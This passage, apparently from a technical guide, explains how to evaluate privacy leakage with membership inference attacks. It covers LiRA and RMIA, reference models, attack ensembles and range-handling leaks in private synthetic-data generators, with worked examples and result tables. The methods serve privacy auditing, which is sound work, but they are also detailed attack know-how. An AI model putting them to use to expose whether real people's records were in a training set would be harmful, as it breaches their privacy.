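When tuning logistic regression, it makes sense to try penalties that differ by factors of ten, since the best value can vary greatly with the number of features. For a random forest, the number of features considered at each split is more important to tune than the number of trees. Beyond a few hundred, extra trees mostly make the scores more stable, whereas considering a third of the features instead of the square root of their number can make rare signals much easier to find. Boosting needs a small step size and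 early stopping, and a neural network needs several runs with different starting weights.

Evaluators should do all of this tuning on validation data, before they look at the test results. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from an attack on predictive models that tries to infer membership from a device's power consumption. The researchers compared logistic regression, a random forest and Extra Trees, a variant of the random forest that chooses split thresholds at random. Four shadow models supplied 16,000 labelled examples, and both tree methods used 500 trees. Extra Trees did best on the validation data, and the researchers fixed that choice before attacking the target models.

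Comparing classifiers can also guide the next step. If a forest clearly beats logistic regression, the signal probably involves thresholds or interactions, and boosting or product features may find more of it. If logistic regression wins, the signal is probably spread across many features, and a weaker L2 penalty or more shadow models may help. If both perform close to random guessing, it is usually better to try different features before tuning either classifier further.

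## Features and classifiers when the target is a predictive model

When the target is a predictive model, the evaluator still has to choose which outputs to use and how to turn them into a guess about membership. Between 2016 and 2023, the strongest published attacks moved from trained neural classifiers to fairly simple formulas. The most important change was to compare the target's output on a record with other models' outputs on the same record.

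### How much of the confidence vector an attack needs

Shokri and colleagues gave their attack classifier the target model's full vector of class probabilities. They trained a separate neural network for each class, with one hidden layer of 64 units, because the vectors differ between classes. They also tested the attack when the target model returns less than the full vector. One target model sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, and another predicted which of 100 procedures a Texas hospital patient had.

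| Output the attacker sees | Attack accuracy, shoppers | Attack accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 probabilities | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The three highest | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The highest only | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| The predicted class, without a probability | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The 97 lowest probabilities made no measurable difference to accuracy, but removing the last remaining probability lowered it by 23 percentage points for the shoppers and 9 for the patients.

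*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang et al., 2018) simplified the attack to one shadow model and one attack network, with the three highest probabilities in descending order as features. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the attack had 95% precision (the share of records labelled as members that were members) and 95% recall (the share of members it found). The original design, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack networks, had 95% precision and 94% recall. Sorting the probabilities also discards the class names, so the attack can transfer between unrelated tasks. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack on the image classifier had 94% precision and 93% recall.

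However, this target was unusually easy to attack, because its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training images than on new ones. An attacker who labels every correctly classified record a member has a true positive rate equal to the model's training accuracy and a false positive rate equal to its test accuracy, so the advantage is the gap between them. A gap of 0.78 gives an attack accuracy of 0.89 without any shadow model. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) found that this rule often did as well as a shadow-model attack. It is therefore a useful baseline, and an attack classifier that doesn't beat it has learned little from the probabilities.

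Salem and colleagues also tried an attack with no trained classifier, which labels a record a member if the highest probability in the target's output vector exceeds a threshold. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets and hardly changed when they used the vector's standard deviation or entropy instead. To set the threshold, they queried the target with 1,000 random inputs, which they treated as non-members. Choosing a threshold that 10% of these inputs exceeded worked well on most datasets.

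### When the choice of attack classifier matters

*Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (Truex et al., 2018) compared four model families: decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Each family was used as the target, the shadow model and the attack classifier. The table shows the attack accuracy when the target was a decision tree trained on CIFAR-10, a similar image collection with 10 classes.

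| Attack classifier | Decision-tree shadow model | K-nearest-neighbour shadow model | Logistic-regression shadow model | Naive Bayes shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 90.4% | 85.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 90.0% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 61.1% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 90.4% | 89.9% | 90.5% | 63.7% |

The four attack classifiers are within half a percentage point of each other when the shadow model is of the same family as the target, but they differ by 30 points when the shadow model is a logistic regression. The decision-tree attack probably learned precise cut-offs that suited the confidences of logistic regression but not those of a tree.

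Truex and colleagues conclude that the target model and its data matter more than the attacker's choices. This is true on average. When all three models came from the same family, the attack on CIFAR-10 was 90.4% accurate against decision trees and 50.0% accurate, no better than guessing, against naive Bayes. But an evaluator runs only one configuration, and the decision-tree attack with the logistic-regression shadow model would have made a very leaky model look fairly safe.

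### Simple thresholds against neural attack classifiers

By 2019, some researchers had replaced the attack network with a threshold on the target model's confidence in the correct class. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) used this rule for most of its experiments and reported that its accuracy was close to a neural classifier's. The rule is equivalent to a threshold on the loss, the error that the model minimises during training, because the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct class.

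Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, compared several such rules. One uses the entropy of the prediction vector, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is low when the model is sure of its answer. Entropy ignores whether the answer is right, so they proposed a modified version that includes the correct class y:

−(1 − p_y) ln p_y − Σ pᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ), where the sum runs over all the other classes

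Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.11 whichever diagnosis is correct. The modified entropy is 0.0006 if the first diagnosis is correct and 8.4 if the second is, so only the modified entropy distinguishes a confident correct prediction from a confident wrong one.

One study used a shadow model to set a separate threshold for each class and compared the results with those of an earlier neural-network attack on the same targets.

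| Target | Neural classifier | Entropy | Modified entropy | Confidence in the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 67.6% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Texas hospital | 63.0% | 60.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% |

These thresholds use only information contained in the full vector and the correct label. A neural network with access to both still falls six points behind them on CIFAR-100, probably because of its design or training rather than missing information. Song and Mittal point to badly chosen settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. They also found that two published defences looked much stronger against neural classifiers than against thresholds.

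Their experiments on the hospital data separate the effects of features and classifiers. Using a better feature, modified entropy instead of entropy, raised attack accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% with the same kind of threshold. Using a better decision rule, a confidence threshold for each class instead of one overall, raised it from 64.7% to 67.8%.

Threshold attacks didn't always outperform trained classifiers. On a dataset of location check-ins, the best of six neural attacks reached 81.1%, compared with 78.1% for the best threshold attack. Song and Mittal therefore recommend using threshold attacks as well as trained classifiers in an evaluation.

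A trained classifier provides a membership score, which an attacker could use to act only on the most confident guesses. Leino and Fredrikson found that these scores were often unreliable. Raising the score threshold of a shadow-model attack sometimes lowered its precision, the share of its membership predictions that were correct.

### Calibrating the score for each record

An attack with one threshold per class still treats all records in a class alike. Yet some records are easy to classify even for a model that was not trained on them, while others get high confidence only if the model was trained on them. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) shows this limitation by rewriting the shadow-model attack as a test whose threshold depends only on the class label.

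The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts for this difference. It works as follows.

1. **Train reference models.** The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the data, chosen so that each record is in half of them. The same models can then serve for every record.
2. **Rescale the confidence.** For each record, the attacker converts every model's confidence p in the correct class to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This logit scale makes the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
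3. **Fit two normal distributions.** One describes φ for models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. The other describes φ for models that did not, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out.
4. **Score the target model.** The attacker computes φ for the target model and divides its density under the first distribution by its density under the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

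For example, suppose a model predicts the correct diagnosis for two patients with a confidence of 0.98, and all the standard deviations are 1.

| | Typical patient | Unusual patient |
|---|---|---|
| φ for the target model | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Mean φ of models trained without the patient | 4.0 | 0 |
| Mean φ of models trained with the patient | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.84 | About 1,900 |

A loss threshold would score the two patients identically, but LiRA gives slight evidence that the typical patient was not in the training data and very strong evidence that the unusual one was. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio, which ranks records in the same order as the ratio itself. Here the logarithm would be −0.18 for the typical patient and 7.57 for the unusual one.

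Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same image classifiers, using 256 shadow models for the attacks that needed them.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Neural classifier for each class | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
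| Modified entropy, by class | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Loss threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The first three attacks have almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attack that sets a separate loss threshold for each record is less accurate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, that attack finds several times as many members as any of the first three.

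### Which parts of LiRA improve the attack

Carlini and colleagues also added the parts of LiRA one at a time. The full version is called online because the attacker must train models on the target record after learning which record it is. An offline version takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record, and measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. If the unusual patient were a non-member, the probability of a φ of at least 3.89 would be about 0.00005.

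| Version of the attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, online | TPR at 0.1% FPR, offline |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus a threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Plus logit scaling | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Plus normal distributions | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Plus altered copies of the image | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Logit scaling is a reversible transformation of the confidence, so in principle it adds no information. It still more than tripled the offline result, because subtracting an average works better on the new scale. In the online attack, using normal distributions helped more than logit scaling because they account for how much each record's scores vary.

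The target model trained on mirrored and shifted versions of its images, so its confidence on these altered copies is further evidence of membership. Querying two versions of an image gave most of the benefit, and querying 18 worked as well as querying all 162. But without the comparison with reference models, logit scaling and extra queries together found only 0.1% of members, which is no better than guessing.

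Rounding can also erase the differences between records when the model's confidence is very close to 1. Carlini and colleagues got better results by adding the probabilities of all the other classes than by subtracting the top probability from 1. The small probabilities that didn't affect the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack can therefore help at low false positive rates. Across different ways of expressing the model's output, the AUC stayed between 0.68 and 0.72, while the true positive rate at low false positive rates varied by orders of magnitude.

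The normal distributions also let the attack extrapolate to rare events. A related method, Attack R, ranks the target model's confidence against the reference models' confidences. With 256 reference models, the lowest false positive rate it can target is 1/256, or about 0.4%, so it can't target 0.1%.

### Getting by with few reference models

Training 256 models is feasible for small image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues' models take six minutes each, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. If each model took a week, it would take nearly five years. LiRA weakens quickly with fewer than 64 models, because a few values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. With so few models, it helps to use one standard deviation for all members and another for all non-members.

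Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for this problem. It first divides the target model's confidence in a record's correct class by the average confidence of the reference models:

r(x) = target model's confidence on x / average reference confidence on x

The attacker computes the same ratio for many records z from the population. The membership score is the share of them for which

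r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ

where γ is a setting of at least 1.

Suppose the reference models' average confidence is 0.985 for the typical patient and 0.74 for the unusual one. If the target model's confidence is 0.98 for both, the ratios of target to reference confidence are 0.99 and 1.32. Suppose also that five people from the population have ratios of 0.90, 0.97, 1.02, 1.10 and 1.40, and that γ is 1. The typical patient's ratio exceeds two of these five, giving a score of 0.4, and the unusual patient's exceeds four, giving a score of 0.8. Comparing a patient with other people shows whether a ratio of 1.32 is unusually high for this model, which a few reference models could not establish from that patient's record alone.

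On CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues got the following results, averaged over 10 target models.

| Reference models | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, both offline | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 4, LiRA online and RMIA offline | 0.670 | 0.710 | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 127, both offline | 0.552 | 0.717 | 1.37% | 4.18% |
| 254, both online | 0.720 | 0.723 | 3.39% | 4.31% |

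With a single reference model, an evaluator using LiRA would have concluded that the target was nearly safe, while RMIA detected most of the leakage, measured by AUC, that was found with 254 models. Both attacks use the same confidence from the target model, so RMIA's gain comes from its better scoring rule and its use of population records. RMIA needs many of these records. In a separate test, its AUC rose from 0.587 with 25 population records to 0.683 with 2,500, and barely improved after that.

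Published results disagree on how well offline LiRA performs. Carlini and colleagues reported that it found at most 20% fewer members than the online version at an FPR of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and got much weaker offline results, and they note that others had too. It would be sensible to compare the two versions on a small model before relying on offline LiRA.

### The ranking in 2026 and mismatched reference models

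LiRA is still the main benchmark. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the state of the art among attacks that use reference models. The paper also cites evidence that the core signal comes from the difference between predictions on members and non-members, rather than from a complex attack classifier.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) review recent comparisons in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* and conclude that newer attacks do better with limited resources but do not outperform LiRA with more than 128 shadow models. This conflicts with the last row of the RMIA table, although on CIFAR-100 with 254 models LiRA had the higher AUC (0.915 against 0.910), and the difference in the true positive rate was small compared with the variation between target models. With hundreds of reference models,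 the two attacks seem close enough that an evaluator should run both, which takes little extra compute once the models exist. The case for RMIA is much stronger with one to four reference models, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) also highlights that RMIA needs fewer models.

In its comparison of attacks, *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) used 256 shadow models for LiRA, 128 for RMIA and 10 for some older attacks, following the original papers' recommendations where they existed. It proposes replacing ordinary shadow models with models that imitate the target, and reports that the imitating models predicted the target's confidence scores better than ordinary ones did.

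Attack performance depends on how closely the attacker's data matches the target's training data, as well as on the number of reference models. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the two datasets had no records in common, but found fewer members when they came from different sources. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using reference models trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset that includes other images. All the attacks became weaker, but RMIA still clearly outperformed the others, with an AUC up to 25% higher than LiRA's when both used two reference models.

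Using the wrong kind of shadow model can be worse. When Salem and colleagues used one from a different family than the target, such as a random forest to attack a neural network, the attack performed poorly. They recovered most of the lost performance by training a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression as shadow models, then training the attack on their pooled outputs. For an audit of one's own model, it is simpler to train the shadow models with the target's training code.

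Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overstated LiRA's strength because they attacked overconfident models and chose the threshold using the target model's own members. In their experiments, standard methods for reducing overfitting weakened the attack considerably, and starting from a pretrained model weakened it further. When they set the threshold using only shadow models, the actual false positive rate differed from the intended one. A data holder should therefore test the model it plans to release, with its real training settings, instead of relying on benchmark figures.

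Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* that different attacks identify different members, so even a well-matched LiRA can miss members that other attacks find.

### Gradients and other internal signals

An attacker with a copy of the model can also use features from its internal calculations. The most common is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the model's weights should change to reduce its error on the record. After training, this gradient may be smaller for a member than for a non-member.

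Song and Mittal re-examined an earlier study that had reported a large benefit from gradients. On CIFAR-100, the study's neural attack rose from 67.7% with outputs alone to 74.3% with gradients. But a simple confidence threshold reached 73.7%, so most of the apparent benefit came from comparing the gradient attack with a weak classifier. On the hospital data, the gradient attack reached 68.3%, only slightly above the best threshold's 67.8%. The shopper data are the exception, with 73.4% for gradients and 67.6% for the best attack on outputs alone.

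The same earlier study found that an attack using the values from the model's hidden layers as well as its outputs did no better than one using the outputs alone. The study's gradient attack assumed that the attacker already knew some of the training records.

Leino and Fredrikson developed an attack that doesn't make that assumption. It looks for features that the model relies on by accident. In their example, a face-recognition model was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. The model recognised him by his face in other photographs but by the background in this one, which suggests that this photograph was in the training data. The model's output alone would not reveal this, because it identified him correctly either way. They report that their attack outperformed earlier ones that used only outputs, though that comparison predates LiRA and RMIA.

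In their summary of the later evidence, Jebreel and colleagues report marginal gains at best and find that a record's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. It therefore makes sense to start with outputs and reference models, and to add gradients when the evaluator has the model's weights and a strong output-based attack to compare against.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. The simplest membership score for a passage is its average loss, which is lower when the model assigns its tokens higher probabilities. This score can misidentify members because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A common legal disclaimer has a low loss in nearly any model, while an unusual medical note may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

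*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) identifies the main weakness of attacks without calibration as their inability to reliably distinguish easy non-members from hard members. One popular alternative to averaging the loss over all tokens is to average it over only the least likely ones. With a setting of 20%, this means using the 10 lowest-probability tokens in a 50-token passage. This feature works better than the average loss in some tests, but it still doesn't account for how hard those tokens would be for another model.

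Carlini and colleagues tested calibration on a small GPT-2 model that they trained on 500,000 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At an FPR of 0.1%, a single loss threshold identified 0.1% of members, the same as guessing. A separate loss threshold for each sentence identified 1.0%, and full LiRA identified 1.4%. The comparison with reference models accounts for most of the gain here, whereas on CIFAR-10 the other parts of LiRA increased the result fivefold.

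These figures don't carry over directly to today's large language models. The small model was trained on each sentence 20 times, so it had far more opportunity to memorise its training data than a large model that goes through its text once. Training hundreds of large reference models is also too expensive, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* notes that this cost often makes even the standard membership game impractical. Poor results from an uncalibrated attack on a large model are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Good results may only reflect a difference between the member and non-member texts.

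Evaluators of fine-tuned models are in a better position because they can use the original model as a reference. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its medical notes, the original model was not trained on those notes. Subtracting its loss on a note from the fine-tuned model's loss removes much of the effect of ordinary wording. Training a few more reference models on other samples of notes would make the comparison closer, because those models would also have learned how medical notes are written.

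### Attacks in evaluation software

Many evaluators run attacks from a software package, so the leakage they report can depend on the package's default attack. Readers can infer little about the strength of a test from the package's name. Song and Mittal state that Google's TensorFlow Privacy library includes their evaluation methods, and Carlini and colleagues published the code for LiRA in a research folder of the same project. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, Song and Mittal's modified-entropy attack found 0.1% of members and LiRA found 8.4%, so two evaluators who both used code from TensorFlow Privacy could report results that differ by a factor of 84.

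ML Privacy Meter, another open-source project, has a research folder with the code for RMIA and Attack R, according to Zarifzadeh and colleagues. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and SACRO-ML also provide membership attacks. For any of these packages, the evaluator should check which attack the chosen function runs, which outputs it uses, and whether it trains a classifier or applies a threshold. The evaluator should also check the number of reference models, since a setting that suits RMIA can make LiRA little better than guessing. Because defaults can change between releases, setting these options explicitly and recording the software version is safer.

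When the target classifier takes little compute to train, a sensible minimum set of attacks is the correctness rule, a confidence threshold for each class, and both LiRA and RMIA with at least 64 shared reference models. If compute allows only a few reference models, RMIA should replace LiRA as the main attack. A trained attack classifier is most useful when it combines several different signals, such as gradients or outputs on altered copies of a record, and its features should include the calibrated score.

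## What a single attack configuration misses

An evaluator who runs one attack will often miss leakage that another attack would find. Ward and colleagues built Synth-MIA, a Python library of 13 attacks on synthetic tables, to address this. An evaluator can run any of the attacks without knowing which generator made the table. Some use only the synthetic data, and others also use reference records from the same population.

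### Ten attacks on 48 datasets

Ward and colleagues ranked ten of these attacks on synthetic versions of 48 public datasets, made by nine generators with five random seeds each. Gen-LRA, which measures how much more likely nearby synthetic records become when the target is added to the reference data, ranked first most often. It had the highest AUC on 25.4% of the synthetic datasets and the highest TPR at 10% FPR on 28.7%. Some other attack was stronger on roughly three in four datasets, and every attack ranked first at least occasionally.

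The ranking also depends on the metric. The table gives average ranks for five of the ten attacks, where 1 is best.

| Attack | Evidence it uses | Rank by AUC | Rank by TPR at 0% FPR | Rank by TPR at 10% FPR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | Numbers of synthetic and reference records among the target's nearest neighbours | 3.60 | 6.52 | 3.85 | 0.12 s |
| Gen-LRA | Change in the likelihood of nearby synthetic records | 4.00 | 3.72 | 3.73 | 27.14 s |
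| DCR-Diff | Distances to the closest synthetic and reference records | 4.57 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 0.15 s |
| DCR | Distance to the closest synthetic record | 4.93 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 0.14 s |
| DOMIAS | Density of synthetic records relative to reference records | 5.23 | 4.59 | 5.51 | 0.53 s |

Of the ten attacks, DPI has the best average rank by AUC but the worst when no false positives are allowed. Its score is a ratio of two small counts, so many records probably tie for the highest score. If one of them is a non-member, any threshold that flags members also flags that non-member.

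Ward and colleagues conclude that an audit should run every available attack and report the maximum leakage, defined as the highest true positive rate that any attack achieves at a false positive rate of at most α. The extra computation is modest. Running the full set of attacks took about three minutes per synthetic dataset on average and ten at most, and Gen-LRA accounted for most of the time.

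Running only one attack probably missed little in many cases, because there was little leakage to find. The average of the best AUCs ranged from 0.536 to 0.594 across generators. Ward and colleagues also report that 2% to 5% of training records were perfectly detectable, meaning that at least one attack found them at an FPR of zero. That figure is less reliable for the smallest datasets, because a table of 500 records left only 50 non-members for the test, and an attack that ranks records at random will place about 2% of members above all 50.

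### Attacks with similar scores find different people

Reporting the maximum still describes only one attack's successes. Wang and colleagues examined which records each of seven attacks on predictive models detects. In the main experiment, the target model trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, another 15,000 served as non-members, and the attacker had 30,000 more for shadow models. They ran each attack six times with different random seeds and set each run's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%.

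An attack's coverage is the set of members that at least one run detects, and its stability is the set that every run detects. Suppose the first run detects Ann, Bob and Cara, the second detects Bob, Cara and Dev, and the third detects Bob, Cara and Eve. The coverage is all five people, and the stability is Bob and Cara.

They compare two sets of detected members using the Jaccard index, as in the attacks on synthetic text, but count shared members instead of shared words. Two runs of the same attack had an average index below 0.4. If each run detects 100 members, an index of 0.4 means that they agree on about 57. The one exception was a simple loss threshold, which involves no randomness and so detects the same members every time.

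Different attacks agreed even less. For most pairs among the seven attacks, the index was below 0.4 for coverage and below 0.1 for stability. At an FPR of 0.1%, half of the pairs had a stability index below 0.004. An evaluator might still treat four of the attacks as interchangeable, because single runs of them had similar AUCs, between 0.585 and 0.635.

Some of this disagreement is noise, because many of a weak attack's detections are luck. Two attacks that each picked 15% of members at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.08. Luck also inflates coverage. Six independent runs that each flag a random 10% of records would together flag about 47% of both members and non-members.

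Stability across runs is better evidence that attacks detect real differences between records. For three of the attacks, including LiRA, more than 95% of the records flagged in every run were members, compared with 50% for random picks. But at a false positive rate of 1% per run, most attacks found fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members in every run.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the variation between runs to how the attacker shuffles the data and splits it into members and non-members for the shadow models. Changing the shadow models' starting weights altered the consistency of an attack by at most 0.05. Retraining only the attack classifier still changed the results, so training the classifier also adds some randomness. Adding shadow models helped only slightly.

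The features also affect which members the attack detects. Wang and colleagues ran the neural attack of Shokri and colleagues with the target model's highest output, its three highest outputs, or all ten. The sets of members detected with three and ten outputs overlapped more with each other than with the set detected with one. With more outputs, the attack detected more members for which the model's highest output was far above its second highest. An evaluator who changes the feature extractor may therefore get a similar score even though the attack detects different members.

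### Combining attacks

If attacks find different members, combining them should find more. Wang and colleagues combined LiRA, Attack R and two loss-based attacks, calibration and trajectory. The calibration attack subtracts a shadow model's loss from the target's. The trajectory attack trains a copy of the target on the target's own outputs and records how the loss on each image changes during that training.

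The ensembles first combine the six runs of each attack, flagging a record if all, a majority or at least one of the runs flag it, depending on the version. They then label the record a member if at least one of the four attacks flagged it.

| Method | AUC, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 0.635 | 1.0% | 0.852 | 4.2% |
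| All runs agree | 0.863 | 5.0% | 0.978 | 28.0% |
| Majority of runs | 0.858 | 5.6% | 0.961 | 20.8% |
| Any run | 0.841 | 2.5% | 0.913 | 7.7% |

Combining different attacks usually helped more than repeating the same one, and it can add little GPU time. LiRA takes 580 minutes per run, but Attack R can reuse LiRA's shadow models, the trajectory attack adds 17 minutes, and the calibration attack adds 5. Six runs of all four attacks took about 3,500 minutes. Three runs took about 1,700 minutes and found the same 5% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

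An attacker who combines attacks can do better than the best single attack, so reporting only the maximum can understate leakage. For example, if two attacks each find a different 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, the maximum is 5%, but using both finds 10% at an FPR of at most 0.2%. Ward and colleagues argue that the maximum is an exact bound on what attackers can achieve if they can only choose one attack from the library.

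The size of the improvement is harder to trust. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the shadow models on images from a different source than the target's. Each single attack then had an AUC between 0.499 and 0.506, no better than guessing, yet the ensembles reached 0.775 to 0.796. This is possible if attacks agree more often about members than about non-members, but such a large jump is suspicious when every single attack is at chance. The procedure also sets every threshold using the true membership labels of the test records. That alone seems unlikely to explain the jump, but evaluators shouldn't rely on these AUCs until someone has reproduced them with thresholds set on separate data.

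The ensemble also used far more shadow models than the single runs. Each LiRA run used 20, so six runs used 120. An evaluator could instead use all 120 in one stronger attack, and comparing the ensemble with that attack would show how much of the gain comes from combining attacks.

### Private generators with a leak in the code

Differentially private generators give the clearest example of leakage that depends on the attack's features. Stadler and colleagues used histogram features to expose two outliers in the Texas data. The attack worked because the code for PrivBayes and PATEGAN read column ranges and categories directly from the private data.

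*Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Datasets Over Weakly Constrained Domains* (2018) explains why reading the categories from the training data breaks the differential privacy guarantee. Suppose every respondent to a survey gives their gender as male or female except one, who answers "genderqueer". If the generator can produce only answers that occur in its training data, a synthetic record with the answer "genderqueer" proves that this person took part. Without their data, the probability of such a record is 0, and 0 multiplied by e^ε is still 0, so no value of ε permits a nonzero probability when their data is included. The paper proves that a differentially private generator must sometimes be able to produce categories that are absent from the data.

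Reading the numerical ranges can reveal even more, because one extreme value can affect the whole column. Suppose a generator divides hospital charges into 25 equal bins. Without the target, the highest charge is $1 million and each bin is $40,000 wide. Adding the target's $10 million charge widens each bin to $400,000. If the generator draws a random value within each bin, an ordinary bill of $10,000 can reappear as anything up to $400,000, so the target changes nearly every row of the synthetic table.

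The results on the Texas data suggest that this effect is large. One column of charges had a mean between 9,000 and 11,000 in the real data. When Stadler and colleagues gave a Bayesian-network generator wide ranges from an independent source, the column's mean in the synthetic data was between 218,000 and 232,000.

The random noise that protects the bin counts does not hide the range and may make it easier to see, because the noise gives some empty bins a positive count. The generator then produces records near the top of the range even though only one real person was there.

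### Which features detect the fault

An attack can detect this fault only if its features respond to the range or to the new category. Histogram features do, because records appear in cells that would otherwise be empty. Naive features can also respond to a changed range, because wider bins shift the mean and variance. With naive features and ranges taken from the private data, three of the five Texas outliers had a gain of at most 0.35 at every ε that Stadler and colleagues tested.

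Other features may not detect the fault in this column. Stretching a column by a constant factor leaves its correlations unchanged, so correlation features change only through side effects such as coarser bins. The "at most" counting queries of Meeus and colleagues don't detect an unusually high charge for the same reason that they don't detect the 97-year-old. An evaluator who had chosen the strongest feature set from the earlier comparisons could therefore have missed the fault.

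The choice of target also matters. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) tested this on a table of 4,898 wines in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*. Their target had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where the next highest were 146.5 and 366.5. They trained 200 shadow generators with the target and 200 without it, then gave the attack classifier the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each synthetic column.

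The comparison covered three ways of setting the ranges for PrivBayes and MST, with ε = 1 for the generator and ε = 1 for preparing the data.

| Source of the ranges | Attack result |
|---|---|
| Read directly from the private data | Almost perfect in every case |
| Supplied independently of whether the target is present | No better than guessing, with one exception |
| Estimated from the private data with differential privacy | No better than guessing |

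The private estimate counts records in bins that grow exponentially, adds noise and keeps the outermost bins that clearly contain data. If the bin edges are powers of two, the values 366.5 and 440 both fall between 256 and 512 and give the same upper limit. The noise usually hides a lone value in a higher bin. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), a companion study, also identifies the minimum and maximum of numerical columns as the features that reveal the target.

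When Ganev and colleagues raised the generator's ε to 1,000, which offers almost no formal protection, the attack still failed as long as the range estimate stayed private. It also performed close to chance at every ε for an unusual wine whose values lay within the range of the others. Ganev and colleagues suggest that this attack may be better at detecting faulty range handling than leakage from the generator itself.

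This makes a weak result from these features hard to interpret. After a programmer fixes the ranges, the attack's success may drop from nearly perfect to chance while leakage through other features remains. For example, Houssiau and colleagues did detect leakage from MST using counting queries on different data. Ganev and colleagues tested only one attack on one dataset, so we can infer little from their results about what a stronger attack would have found.

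Fixing the ranges also makes the results less accurate, which may help to explain why the fault is common. Stadler and colleagues took the categories from the public description of the Texas data and the ranges from another year's records. With PrivBayes at ε = 10, the average error in the mean of one charge column was 34,000 when the code used the exact range of the private data and 621,000 when it used the independent range. Ganev and colleagues recommend taking ranges from a trusted outside source, such as a census codebook, or using a private estimate if no such source exists.

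In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six open-source versions of PATE-GAN, three of them by some of the method's original authors. They found 19 privacy violations, and every version leaked more than it should have.

These faults may explain why PATEGAN appeared to exceed its privacy guarantee in tests by Ward and colleagues. On the ten datasets where it leaked most at ε = 1, the best attacks identified an average of 29.8% of members at an FPR of 10%, while the guarantee allows about 27.2% plus a small δ. At an FPR of zero, they identified 19.0%, while the guarantee allows only δ. Ward and colleagues used the Synthcity library's version of PATEGAN, and Ganev and colleagues list Synthcity among the libraries that read ranges from the private data. But choosing the best attack and then the ten worst datasets also inflates these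 averages, so they don't establish a violation on their own.

### Datasets that pass a distance check

Many companies and researchers skip attacks and instead check whether the synthetic records are too close to the real ones. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested whether such checks detect the leakage that attacks find. The usual check measures the distance to closest record (DCR) from each synthetic record to the training data. It takes the 5th percentile of these distances, the value that only 5% of them fall below, and compares it with the 5th percentile for real records not used in training. The dataset passes if the value for the synthetic records is at least as high.

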